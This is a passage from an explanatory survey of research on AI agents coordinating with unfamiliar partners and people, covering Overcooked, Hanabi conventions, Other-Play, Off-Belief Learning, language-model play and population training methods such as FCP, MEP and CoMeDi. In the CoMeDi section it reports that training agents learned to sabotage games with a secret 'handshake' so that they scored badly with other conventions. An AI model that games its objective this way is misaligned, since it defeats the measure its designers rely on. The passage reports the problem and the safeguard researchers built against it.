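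A second experiment replaced learned agents with planners in two of the kitchens. The first planner computed a near-optimal plan for both cooks, took the first step, and replanned after each move by its partner. It outscored the self-play agents when paired with itself, but its score dropped sharply with the proxy, in part because it assumed its partner would move at full speed. A second planner, given an exact model of the proxy, did well with it. A third used the other cloned model instead, and it often got stuck in endless loops with the proxy and scored little or nothing. Both cloned models came from games in the same kitchen, so a planner that relies entirely on a model of its partner can fail even when the model is fairly close.

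### Results with real people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, who each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the clone outscored both others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its advantage was clearest where the clone was good.

| Kitchen | Human games used | Cloned model with its own copy | Agent trained with the clone, playing with people |
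|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 16 | Usually near the human average | Outscored the other agents and human pairs |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 17 | Usually near the human average | Outscored them in one of the two seats; trained poorly for the other |
| Coordination Ring | 16 | Usually near the human average | Outscored the other agents and human pairs |
| Forced Coordination | 12 | Well below the human average | Less successful |
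| Counter Circuit | 15 | Well below the human average | Less successful |

Across all kitchens, the advantage was statistically significant over both self-play (p = 0.01) and PBT (p < 0.01), but it was smaller than in the simulations. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people adapt to an agent's habits, which the proxy could not do. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents kept trying to take one route to the serving counter even when a person was standing in it, and people learned to keep out of the way. This helps inflexible agents most, so a joint score may not show how much of the coordinating the person does.

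The human result also depends on which games are included. The researchers removed 41 of the 300 games. Some were broken, but in many the participants, who knew their partner was an AI, had mostly watched it or got in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over PBT remained significant and the advantage over self-play just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06). Excluding them is reasonable for measuring how well the agent works with someone who is trying to cooperate. But people do test the limits of new machines, and an agent that copes badly with this is a worse partner.

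A conference referee for Carroll and colleagues' paper noted that the human study's error bars overlapped in all but two kitchens. Another pointed out that a fixed order of kitchens could let learning in one affect scores in the next. The order was the same for all three agents, so it should not favour any of them overall, but it makes comparisons between kitchens less reliable.

*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, from 2024, reports that 58% of the actions in the recorded human games are "do nothing", and suggests that the game ran too fast for people to react. If so, a model cloned from those games partly imitates people who could not keep up.

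The benefit of training with a cloned partner also depends on how good the clone is. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, dropped the hand-chosen facts and tried to train one model for many kitchens, using data from simulated humans who played one game in each of 40 kitchens. The plain clone never delivered a soup when paired with itself. It had learned mostly to wait, because waiting was the most common action. Agents trained with it did worse with the simulated humans than self-play agents did.

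Yang and colleagues fixed this by starting from a self-play agent's weights and fitting them to the human data. The model could already cook and only had to learn how people fall short. Agents trained with the improved clone scored highest in almost all of the five test kitchens, though sometimes by slim margins. In a fast, simple game like this one, assuming that a person plays perfectly can be better than relying on a bad model of how they play.

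### Unfamiliar states or clashing conventions

Carroll and colleagues saw two problems when their self-play agents played with people. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only one of the two pots, so if the person filled the other, the agent waited for soup that would never come. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually relied on everyone walking in one particular direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept colliding with a person who went the other way.

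The collisions look like a clash of conventions. The agent may have waited simply because it had never seen the second pot in use and had not learned how to respond. Training with a cloned partner would help with either problem. The clone acts more like a person than a self-play agent does, and it is also more erratic, so the agent sees more of the kitchen's possible states.

Carroll and colleagues thought this second explanation was unlikely to be the main one. PBT should expose an agent to more variety, but it had not helped, and the planners had trouble even though they could plan from any state. Neither result is decisive. A population of three provides little variety, and the joint planner failed partly because it misjudged the partner's speed, which is a separate problem from being in an unfamiliar state.

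*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) first demonstrated the difference with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of N buttons. The button lights one of 2N bulbs, and Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. Whether the bulb's number is odd or even always reveals the answer, so the two don't need to agree on a code. Yet when the researchers trained ten pairs by self-play, each Bob succeeded with his own Alice and failed with others, because he had learned only about the few bulbs his partner lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone.

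They then tested how much of the trouble in Overcooked was of this kind. For each kitchen they trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and another ten by a modified procedure:

1. The program pairs the ten agents in every combination and records their games.
2. It saves every tenth state from these games in a store.
3. Each agent continues to train by self-play, but every game starts from a state drawn at random from the store.
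4. The program repeats the cycle ten times, keeping the total amount of training the same as for the ordinary agents.

The agents see the situations that strangers create, but never train with a stranger, so they cannot develop shared conventions. Any improvement in cross-play should therefore come from familiarity with more states. The table shows average scores; each soup is worth 20 points.

| Kitchen | Ordinary, own partner | Ordinary, stranger | More states, own partner | More states, stranger |
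|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states causes most of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners. The evidence is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the extra states removed almost nine-tenths of the gap, compared with a little over half in Counter Circuit and about two-fifths in Coordination Ring. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* describes walking clockwise and anticlockwise as equally successful strategies in the ring, so some of the remaining gap there may well come from partners following different conventions.

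The procedure is better suited to diagnosis than to preparing an agent for people. The saved states came from games among the same ten agents that later met in the test, and a designer has no comparable supply of states from games with future users. A greater variety of states can also lower the average reward. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) found this drop in Overcooked, even though the variety improved results on tests written specifically for awkward situations.

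The first two rows of the table show that separately trained agents lost almost nothing with each other in Cramped Room, yet that was one of the kitchens where practising with a human model helped most with real people. Independent runs of one algorithm can evidently behave so alike that a cross-play test misses problems that people expose. Gessler and colleagues found such a problem when playing with Carroll and colleagues' agents in Cramped Room. If a person left plates on several counters, the agents could stop in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion. Even agents that had trained with a human model did this, which suggests that the model had not reproduced enough of what people do.

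Gessler and colleagues judge the original game unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination, but researchers still use it. For example, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) evaluated agents in all five kitchens.

### A kitchen where the cooks must communicate

In the original game both cooks see everything, so neither has anything to tell the other. Gessler and colleagues' redesigned version, OvercookedV2, limits how far each cook can see and adds several ingredients. The program picks a recipe at random, and sometimes the starting positions too, and displays the recipe on a sign that may be visible to only one cook. The researchers designed three types of kitchen around the problem of communicating the recipe.

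- In Grounded Coordination, the cook who sees the sign can press a button that shows the recipe to the other. Pressing it costs points.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct. They can try a signal and keep it if it works.
- In Demo Cook, they have neither. The informed cook has to show what the recipe is by putting an ingredient in the pot.

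The researchers repeated the comparison, again with ten agents per method. These are the scores for the simpler kitchen of each type.

| Kitchen type | Ordinary, own partner | Ordinary, stranger | More states, own partner | More states, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| Demo Cook | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |

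Self-play pairs invented private codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, to avoid the penalty for pressing the button. Strangers didn't understand these codes, so the agents stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup. Training from more states helped a lot in Demo Cook, perhaps because an ingredient in the pot is part of the recipe as well as a signal. In the other two kitchens, agents paired with strangers still had average scores below zero.

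Two methods designed for unfamiliar partners did not solve the problem either: other-play, from Hu and colleagues' work on zero-shot coordination, and Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a varied set of partners. Fictitious Co-Play had the best result with strangers in the Grounded Coordination kitchen, an average of 46, but even with its own partner it averaged only 64, less than half of what ordinary self-play achieved. Gessler and colleagues think a larger set of training partners might have helped it, but they expect the kitchens with delivery feedback to need an agent that changes its signals during the game according to how its partner responds.

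## 2020 to 2026: Hanabi and conventions that outsiders cannot read

Self-play agents developed private codes in Hanabi years before similar codes appeared in OvercookedV2. These agents often use a hint about a colour or a rank to send a message that has little to do with either. Since 2020, researchers have developed two main ways to keep agents from learning such codes, Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning. Neither uses human data, so their success with people depends on how many human conventions follow from the game itself.

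### A code inside the hints

*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an agent that averaged just over 24 of 25 points when playing with a copy of itself. When it hinted "red" or "yellow", its partner played the newest card in its hand more than 80% of the time. Players usually know least about the card they have just drawn, so a single hint that means "play it" is very useful. For example, if the partner's newest card is a playable blue 1 and an older card is a red 4, the agent can hint "red" to get the blue 1 played. A person would assume the hint was about the red card.

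Nothing in the rules favours red and yellow over green and white for this purpose. About 40% of what the agents knew about their cards came from conventions, and the rest from the literal content of hints and from counting cards.

Bard and colleagues paired such agents with partners they had not trained with, using ten agents from separate runs and one of a different design. All scored at least 20 with copies of themselves, but scores dropped sharply in mixed pairs, and some agents scored almost nothing with any other agent. One agent used colour hints to mark the partner's fourth card as safe to discard, while another used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play. Bard and colleagues also paired learned agents with SmartBot, a hand-written program. SmartBot was written on the assumption that no player would make certain moves, and it crashed when the learned agents made them.

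### The lever game and Other-Play

Hu and colleagues illustrated the problem in 2020 with a game simple enough to solve by hand. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they pull the same lever, earning 1 for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth.

A self-play pair settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1 and earns 1 every time. Agents from separate runs pick the same lever only about one time in nine, so they average 0.11. They would earn 0.9 if both pulled the odd lever, but self-play never chooses it because the other nine pay more with a familiar partner.

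Suppose each stranger pulls the odd lever with probability q and otherwise picks evenly among the nine, having no way to single one out. The average reward is

0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

This is 0.11 when q = 0, 0.9 when q = 1, and below 0.9 for every value in between. The odd lever would be the best choice even if its reward were only 0.12.

Other-Play builds this reasoning into training. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies for the two seats and J their expected total reward. The two methods maximise different things:

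Self-play: J(π₁, π₂)

Other-Play: E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ], with φ drawn at random from Φ

Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, the relabellings of its states, observations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling, and E averages over all the relabellings. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers but leaves the odd one in place. An agent that always pulls lever 3 therefore meets partners that pull each of the nine equally often, and it learns to pull the odd lever instead.

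In Hanabi, Φ contains the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. The program gives each player its own random arrangement in every training game, so when one player hints "red", the other may see a hint about green. A convention such as "red means play your newest card" then stops working. The program doesn't rearrange the ranks, because players must play cards in rank order.

Other-Play requires the designer to know the symmetries in advance, and it removes only the conventions that depend on them. Agents can still agree that a hint of any colour means a particular move, and one of Hu and colleagues' agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) shows that Other-Play can also have several equally good but incompatible solutions, so designers who agree to use it need a shared way to break ties.

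Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the best reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi self-play. SAD agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves but 2.52 with strangers, meaning agents from other training runs. Other-Play alone raised the score with strangers to 15.32. Training agents to also predict whether each card was playable or safe to discard raised it to 17.65 without Other-Play, and combining the two methods raised it to 22.07. Much of the improvement therefore came from encouraging agents to act on what they knew about the cards. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) also found that agents from standard training can do much better with strangers than researchers had assumed, if training strongly rewards random choices and the agents stop choosing randomly when they play.

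Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent.

| | Other-Play agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with people | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Games in which the team lost all its lives | 45% | 85% |

The Other-Play agent did better than the self-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two, which is good evidence that it coordinated better with people. But a hand-written agent in an earlier study had also averaged around 15 points with people, though with different players. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed only in their random starting point, so cross-play tests had again missed problems that appeared in games with people.

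### Off-Belief Learning

Other-Play scrambles the labels that a code depends on. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) instead changes how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. While learning a new policy π₁, the agent assumes that every past action came from a fixed policy π₀ and that both players will follow π₁ from now on. In the first round, π₀ acts at random.

Suppose a player receives a hint and wants to know how likely it is that they hold a certain hand. By Bayes' rule,

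P(hand | hint) ∝ P(hand) × P(hint | hand, π₀)

If the partner picks hints at random, the last term is essentially the same for every hand that fits the hint. The hint then only rules out the hands that do not fit. If it marks a card as red, the player learns that the card is red, but not that it is playable.

The game with a lamp and two animals, which Hayler and colleagues later gave to language models, shows how this affects what an agent does. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can switch on the lamp at no penalty, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal too, or quit with a reward of 1. Bob then either guesses the animal or quits with a reward of 0.5. If he guesses, the pair gains 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Under Off-Belief Learning, Alice's options have these values:

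- **Use the lamp:** Bob treats the signal as random, so a guess is worth 0 on average. He quits, and they get 0.5.
- **Quit:** They get 1.
- **Remove the barrier:** Bob guesses correctly, and they get 10 − 5 = 5.

Alice removes the barrier, and so do agents from other runs. Self-play agents use the lamp and earn 10 with their own partners, but with strangers they lose 10 about as often as they earn 10.

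The separation between past and future is essential. An older approach, the cognitive hierarchy, trains the first agent to respond to a partner who acts at random throughout the game. An Alice trained this way quits for a reward of 1, because she cannot rely on Bob to guess correctly even after he has seen the animal.

In Hanabi, the training works as follows.

1. Copies of π₀ play many games, and a network learns to predict a player's hidden hand from what that player has observed.
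2. At each turn of a new game, the agent in training chooses an action, and the program draws a possible hand from the network's predictions.
3. The program tries the action in an imagined game with that hand, where the partner replies using the current π₁.
4. The rewards from these two moves, plus the estimated value of the position that follows, become the training target for the action.
5. The real game continues with the same action, and the process repeats at the next turn.

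Hu and colleagues prove that a given π₀ leads to only one π₁ for a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices. Independent runs should therefore agree, even if nobody has listed the game's symmetries. The proof requires players to take turns. If they act once, at the same moment, there are no earlier actions to reinterpret and the method is identical to self-play, so it cannot solve the friendly corridor or the lever game.

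### Building conventions back up

An agent that takes every hint literally misses a lot of information, because good partners choose their hints for a reason. To recover some of it, Hu and colleagues repeated the procedure with π₁ as the new π₀. The level-1 agent gives useful hints, so a level-2 agent can infer that a card its partner hinted at is probably useful. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent can infer that the partner knows something against it. Each further level adds one more step of inference.

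The table shows average two-player scores, counting zero when a team runs out of lives. "Clone Bot" is a cloned model of human players.

| Training | With its own copy | With another run | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (self-play) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
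| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores almost 21 without conventions. Most of the improvement comes at level 2, both with agents from other training runs and with Clone Bot.

In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) developed a measure of how far players go beyond the literal content of hints. For every card played, they calculated the probability that it would fail, given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. They then subtracted the actual failure rate.

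| Players | Expected failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |
| Pairs of people | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |

Higher-level agents play cards that look riskier, yet fail less often. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) traced three-quarters of the gap between expected and actual failure rates for level-5 agents to one situation, in which a player immediately plays a card that their partner has hinted by colour. If the hint conveyed only its literal meaning, such a play should fail 41% of the time, but it fails less than 1% of the time. The agents have in effect learned that a colour hint means "play this card". The gap in this situation is 40.3 points for the agents and 40.9 for people, so the agents appear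 to have found a human convention without seeing any human games.

### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Researchers had tested their Hanabi agents with different human proxies, most of them private, so their results were hard to compare. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) introduced a common test. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, whose players follow the H-Group conventions, a published collection of strategies.

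They first trained models to imitate these games. The two-player models often failed in unfamiliar positions and lost all their lives in 11–18% of games with their own copies. The researchers therefore trained them further by self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human play. Training minimised

(1 − λ) × (self-play loss) + λ × D(clone, proxy)

where D measures how much the proxy's action probabilities differ from those of the original clone, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The resulting two-player proxies lost all their lives in at most 0.1% of games. They still predicted 63% of the moves in human games they had not seen, only slightly fewer than the clones did.

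Entrants may train on 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games. They register in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games with the proxies. The proxies stay on the organisers' server so that nobody can train against them. These are the first two-player results.

| Method | Human games used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 |
| Best response to a cloned model | 1,858 | 19.41 |
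| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 |
| Cloned model with further self-play | 1,858 | 12.76 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the conventions in its prompt | None | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without them | None | 5.43 |
| Cloned model | 1,858 | 2.12 |

In Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues found that an agent trained with a cloned model worked better with people than agents trained without human data. In Hanabi, the same approach scored lower than Off-Belief Learning when only 1,858 games were available. But with a clone of the full dataset, it scored 22.59, almost as high as the 22.76 the proxies scored with each other. Human data evidently helps, but these methods need a lot of it.

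Off-Belief Learning had no three-player entry. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, had the highest three-player score, 14.62, but it played only 100 games. Its score was also below the 20.86 that the proxies averaged when playing with each other.

The ranking measures how well agents play with imitations of one well-practised community. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the proxies with people, which they consider the ultimate check. Fukushima and Puphal found that clones of human players kept the conventions people share with Off-Belief Learning agents but lost some that only people use. If the challenge's proxies have the same weakness, they make playing with people look easier than it is.

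### Language models at the table

Language models are trained on text about Hanabi, so they might have learned human conventions without training on recorded games. Describing the H-Group conventions to DeepSeek-R1 nearly doubled its two-player score in the challenge, but its median score was still zero.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in teams of two to five. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. The researchers counted the cards played before a team lost its last life, which is more generous than the challenge's scoring. When they mixed different models, the team's score reliably fell between what the weaker and stronger models scored with copies of themselves. Mixed teams of self-play agents, by contrast, collapsed. The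 difference may be due to the similar human text the models learned from.

The models still disagree about what a hint implies. Hayler and colleagues had them play a smaller version of Hanabi, where a common mistake was to assume that the player giving a hint had followed the "Good Touch Principle", a human convention of hinting only cards that the team will eventually play.

Models also draw conventions from the wording of a task. In a variant of the lever game, one lever paid slightly more than the rest and another was marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro wrote programs that reliably chose the higher-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Either choice would work if everyone made it. People often coordinate on such labels too, but Other-Play is designed to ignore them.

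More capable models are not reliably better at this. In the lamp game, GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 75% of the time, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy of itself made it rely on the lamp almost every time, even though the copies had no consistent code.

Hayler and colleagues then gave every model the same written principles against using arbitrary conventions. The models consistently removed the barrier and earned 5. But in games where partners had time to develop a convention, the principles made the models too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option.

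### Are human conventions out of reach without human data?

Some human conventions are arbitrary, so a method that never sees human play would have to guess them. If people playing Hu and colleagues' lever game customarily pulled the third of nine identical levers, an agent without human data could not infer this from the game. It could do no better than pick one of the nine at random.

Hanabi players teach each other a convention called the "finesse", in which a player hints at one card to ask their partner to play another, in a position they have agreed on beforehand. Fukushima and Puphal looked at 193 cases in which people played a card that no hint had touched, right after a colour hint about another card. Based only on the literal information, 70% of these plays should have failed, but fewer than 6% did. Off-Belief Learning agents rarely make this play at any level. The researchers suggest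 that Off-Belief Learning may be unable to express the convention, because it builds up from a partner whose hints are only about the cards they touch.

Agents can also develop such a convention without human data. The self-play code in which "red" meant "play your newest card" used a hint about one card to get another played. An agent can discover the general idea alone, but it can't know which version a group of people has adopted.

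In the challenge, Off-Belief Learning scored about 1.5 points less than the best response trained on the full human dataset, which gives a rough estimate of how much an agent loses without human data. The real loss could be larger with players who rely heavily on the finesse, if the proxies imitate it poorly, and smaller with casual players who have never studied the H-Group conventions. The objection is therefore right in principle, but in two-player Hanabi an agent seems able to earn most of the score without human data.

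Games with people suggest that a general expectation about hints may matter more than any specific code. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 games in which 228 people played with one of three hand-written agents, assigned at random for each game. One agent, Intentional, chose each hint to prompt a particular action from the person. Another, Outer, simply gave informative hints. When people played a card right after a hint, the play failed 8% of the time with Intentional and 31% with Outer. People apparently took a hint as a request to act, whether or not the agent had chosen it for that purpose. Two participants contributed more than half of the human plays, but the difference also appeared when the researchers compared the same person's games with both agents.

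In the same data, when people played a card that no hint had touched, the play failed 84% of the time, compared with the 72% expected from the literal information. In human pairs, such plays failed 22% of the time. The human pairs came from hanab.live and were probably more experienced, so skill may explain part of the difference.

Scores also don't fully measure how good a partner an agent is. Fukushima and colleagues cite a 2021 Hanabi study by Siu and colleagues in which people preferred rule-based agents to learned ones with similar scores. Human data can help a great deal when there is enough of it. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports two agents that outscored human experts when playing with strangers.

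People can also develop conventions during a game. An agent trained with Off-Belief Learning cannot, because it interprets every past action as if π₀ had chosen it, even when its partner has repeatedly shown that a hint means something else. In 2019, Bard and colleagues proposed a test that would reward this kind of learning. An agent watches ten games played by its future teammates before joining them. Ten games are far too few to train a clone, but they might be enough to tell which of several familiar conventions the team is using.

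## 2021 to 2026: training with a varied population of partners

Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning keep an agent from learning arbitrary conventions. Another approach is to train the agent with many partners that follow different conventions, so that it learns to cope with all of them. AlphaStar's league had similarly trained its main agent against a variety of opponents. From 2021, researchers trained cooperative agents with a variety of teammates, and they have since tried several ways of producing that variety.

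### Fictitious Co-Play

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, by a team at DeepMind, introduced Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), a method that most later work builds on.

1. The researchers train 32 agents separately by self-play. Each has a different random starting point, so they can arrive at different conventions.
2. They save three versions of each agent: the untrained network, the version that earned about half the final score, and the finished agent. This gives 96 partners.
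3. They freeze the partners, whose networks then stop changing.
4. A new agent plays each game with a randomly chosen partner and learns a best response to the whole set.

With K partners, the new agent π maximises its average expected reward, where πₖ is partner k:

(1/K) Σₖ J(π, πₖ)

Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) takes its name from fictitious self-play, which uses past versions of an agent as opponents. FCP uses past versions to represent less skilled teammates. These versions require no extra training because every agent passes through these stages as it learns.

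Freezing matters because learning partners would adapt to the new agent. Suppose Ana meets the same person ten times in the friendly corridor, where half of all people always step right and half always step left. If everyone could learn, each successful pass on the right would make both players more likely to step right again, and the population would drift toward one convention. Frozen partners keep stepping to the same side. If Ana always steps right, she passes five times out of ten on average. If she guesses the first time and then matches the side that person steps to, she averages 9.5 passes. The best response is to watch the partner and adapt, which DeepMind's agents could do because their networks had a memory.

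The researchers first tested FCP with other agents, including a human proxy. The table shows the average number of soups per game across the five kitchens.

| Training partners | With the human proxy | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three versions (FCP) | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| All three versions, several network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
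| Finished agents only, several network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

When trained without past versions of its partners, the agent delivered less than half as many soups with the proxy. An agent that has practised only with experts has never had a teammate who hesitates or stands in the way. The number of separately trained partners mattered much less. With past versions included, the score with the proxy was 8.4 for 4 training runs, 10.6 for 32 and 10.8 for 128. Four runs with their past versions prepared an agent better than 32 finished agents did.

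### The study with 114 people

The DeepMind team then recruited 114 people online. In each kitchen, each person played four one-minute games, each with a different agent, for a total of 20 games. After every second game, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. They earned 10 cents per soup, and the average bonus of $6.74 works out to about 3.4 soups per game across all the agents.

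People delivered significantly more soups with the FCP agent than with any other agent (p < 0.001 in each comparison). The table gives the difference in deliveries as a t-statistic, the difference divided by its standard error. In population play, 32 agents had learned together, with none of them frozen.

| FCP compared with | Difference in deliveries (t) | Preference for FCP (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 12.3 | < 0.001 |
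| Population play | 8.2 | 0.011 |
| Agent trained with a cloned human model | 7.8 | 0.047 |
| FCP without past versions | 14.4 | 0.003 |

The evidence that people preferred FCP is weaker than the evidence that they scored more with it, especially when FCP is compared with the agent trained on human data. People clearly preferred the human-data agent to the population-play agent (p = 0.003), although they delivered about the same number of soups with each.

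The result does not show that human data is unnecessary, because the cloned models were trained on little of it. They came from only five recorded games per kitchen, half of which the researchers set aside for the human proxy, whereas Carroll and colleagues had used 12 to 17.

The FCP agent's movements help to explain its success. In kitchens with two pots, it used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. The same preference had left Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents waiting for soup that never came. One participant noticed that some partners walked around a person in their way, while others got stuck until the person moved.

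### Rewarding unusual actions

FCP leaves variety largely to chance, since separate runs may happen to learn the same convention. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, instead reward partners for acting differently. In their method, MEP, an agent that takes action a in state s receives

r − α log π̄(a | s)

Here r is the game's reward, π̄(a | s) is the average probability that the population's agents give to action a in state s, and α sets the size of the bonus. If the population steps right 90% of the time and left 10% of the time, stepping left earns a bonus of 2.30α and stepping right only 0.11α.

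The bonus raises the entropy of the average policy, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are. This entropy can be high because the agents differ from one another or because each acts randomly. If one agent's convention is always to step right and another's is always to step left, their average policy is an even split, with an entropy of 0.69. Two agents that each flip a coin have the same average policy but follow no convention. Zhao and colleagues saw both effects in Overcooked, where the partners had more varied routines but some also left onions in random places.

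MEP also changes how often the agent meets each partner. An agent trained to maximize its average score can do well by exploiting easy partners and neglecting difficult ones. MEP ranks the partners from easiest to hardest by the agent's score with them, cubes each rank and draws partners in proportion to the result. With three partners, the hardest would appear in 75% of games, the next in 22% and the easiest in 3%.

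MEP with five training runs outscored FCP with ten training runs when each played with a human proxy. Zhao and colleagues then tested their agents with people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. MEP had the highest average score across the five kitchens, about the same as human pairs. The paper does not report how many people took part, and it reuses the self-play and population-based training scores from Carroll and colleagues' 2019 study, so those comparisons involve different groups of participants.

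### Partners that don't work well together

A method that rewards different actions counts two cooks as varied if they take different routes to the pot, even when they divide the work in the same way and either could replace the other without affecting the score. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) therefore treats two conventions as different only if players from one score badly with players from the other.

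Their method, CoMeDi, trains conventions one at a time. Let π\* be the earlier convention with which the new one, πₙ, scores best. The new convention maximises

J(πₙ, πₙ) − αJ(πₙ, π\*) + βM(πₙ, π\*)

The first term is its self-play score and the second is its cross-play score, which counts against it. M is a safeguard explained below. Suppose the first convention in the friendly corridor is to step right, with α = 1 and β = 0. A second convention of stepping right would earn 1 − 1 = 0, while stepping left would earn 1 − 0 = 1, so the method finds that convention.

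Agents can lower their cross-play score by sabotaging the game. A cook might begin by putting a plate in an odd place. If its partner follows the same convention, the partner picks up the plate and the two cook normally. If the partner ignores the plate, the cook stops working. Sarkar and colleagues call this signal a handshake. It makes two nearly identical ways of cooking look incompatible, and it produces training partners that behave as no reasonable person would.

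The mixed-play safeguard makes the signal unreliable. For a random part of the game, the program mixes moves from self-play and cross-play. It then switches to self-play without notice and rewards the agents for their score from that point on. A cook that sees an ignored plate may therefore still be in a game where cooking is rewarded.

The researchers tested the safeguard in a small game in which two players move along a line of five positions and score when they land on the same one. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. Without mixed-play, the new convention led a player to step off in 16% of cross-play games. With β = 0.5, no player stepped off, and the new convention scored perfectly in self-play. With β = 1, the new convention repeated the first one in 24% of games.

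The final Overcooked agent trained by self-play while also learning to imitate every convention in the set. Twenty-five people then played with four agents in the Coordination Ring layout.

| Partner | Average score |
|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 |
| CoMeDi without mixed-play | 2.48 |
| Agent trained on partners with different actions | 2.24 |
| Self-play | 2.08 |
| Expert human | 3.25 |

CoMeDi outscored all three other agents (p < 0.001) and, by a narrower margin, the expert human partner (p = 0.045). It was also rated best on every survey question. Participants complained that the self-play agent and the one trained on different actions often blocked them.

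### Partners with hidden preferences

The partners in FCP, MEP and CoMeDi all learned to earn points, but people may have other preferences. Yu and colleagues designed a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where a soup takes either three onions or three tomatoes and the tomatoes are farther away. Every partner in their FCP population learned to make only onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the FCP agent added onions to it and spoiled it.

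Their method, hidden-utility self-play, gives some training partners a different reward:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ records whether an event has occurred, such as picking up a tomato, and the program draws the weights w at random. Two agents then train together, one to maximise this hidden reward and the other to maximise the game's score. The researchers keep the first agent as a partner, select a set of these partners that trigger clearly different events, and add an equal number of MEP partners. The final agent trains with this pool of 36 partners.

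Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy a person might follow, some hidden reward makes it part of an equilibrium. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because a constant reward makes every policy equally good. The method's practical value depends on whether random weights on a few events produce the preferences that people actually have.

The researchers first tested the agents with scripted partners. In the Distant Tomato kitchen, with a partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the new agent averaged 278 points, while agents from three other population methods averaged 16 to 23. The researchers then recruited 60 volunteers and divided them into five groups, one per kitchen. Participants first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, then tried to score as many points as possible.

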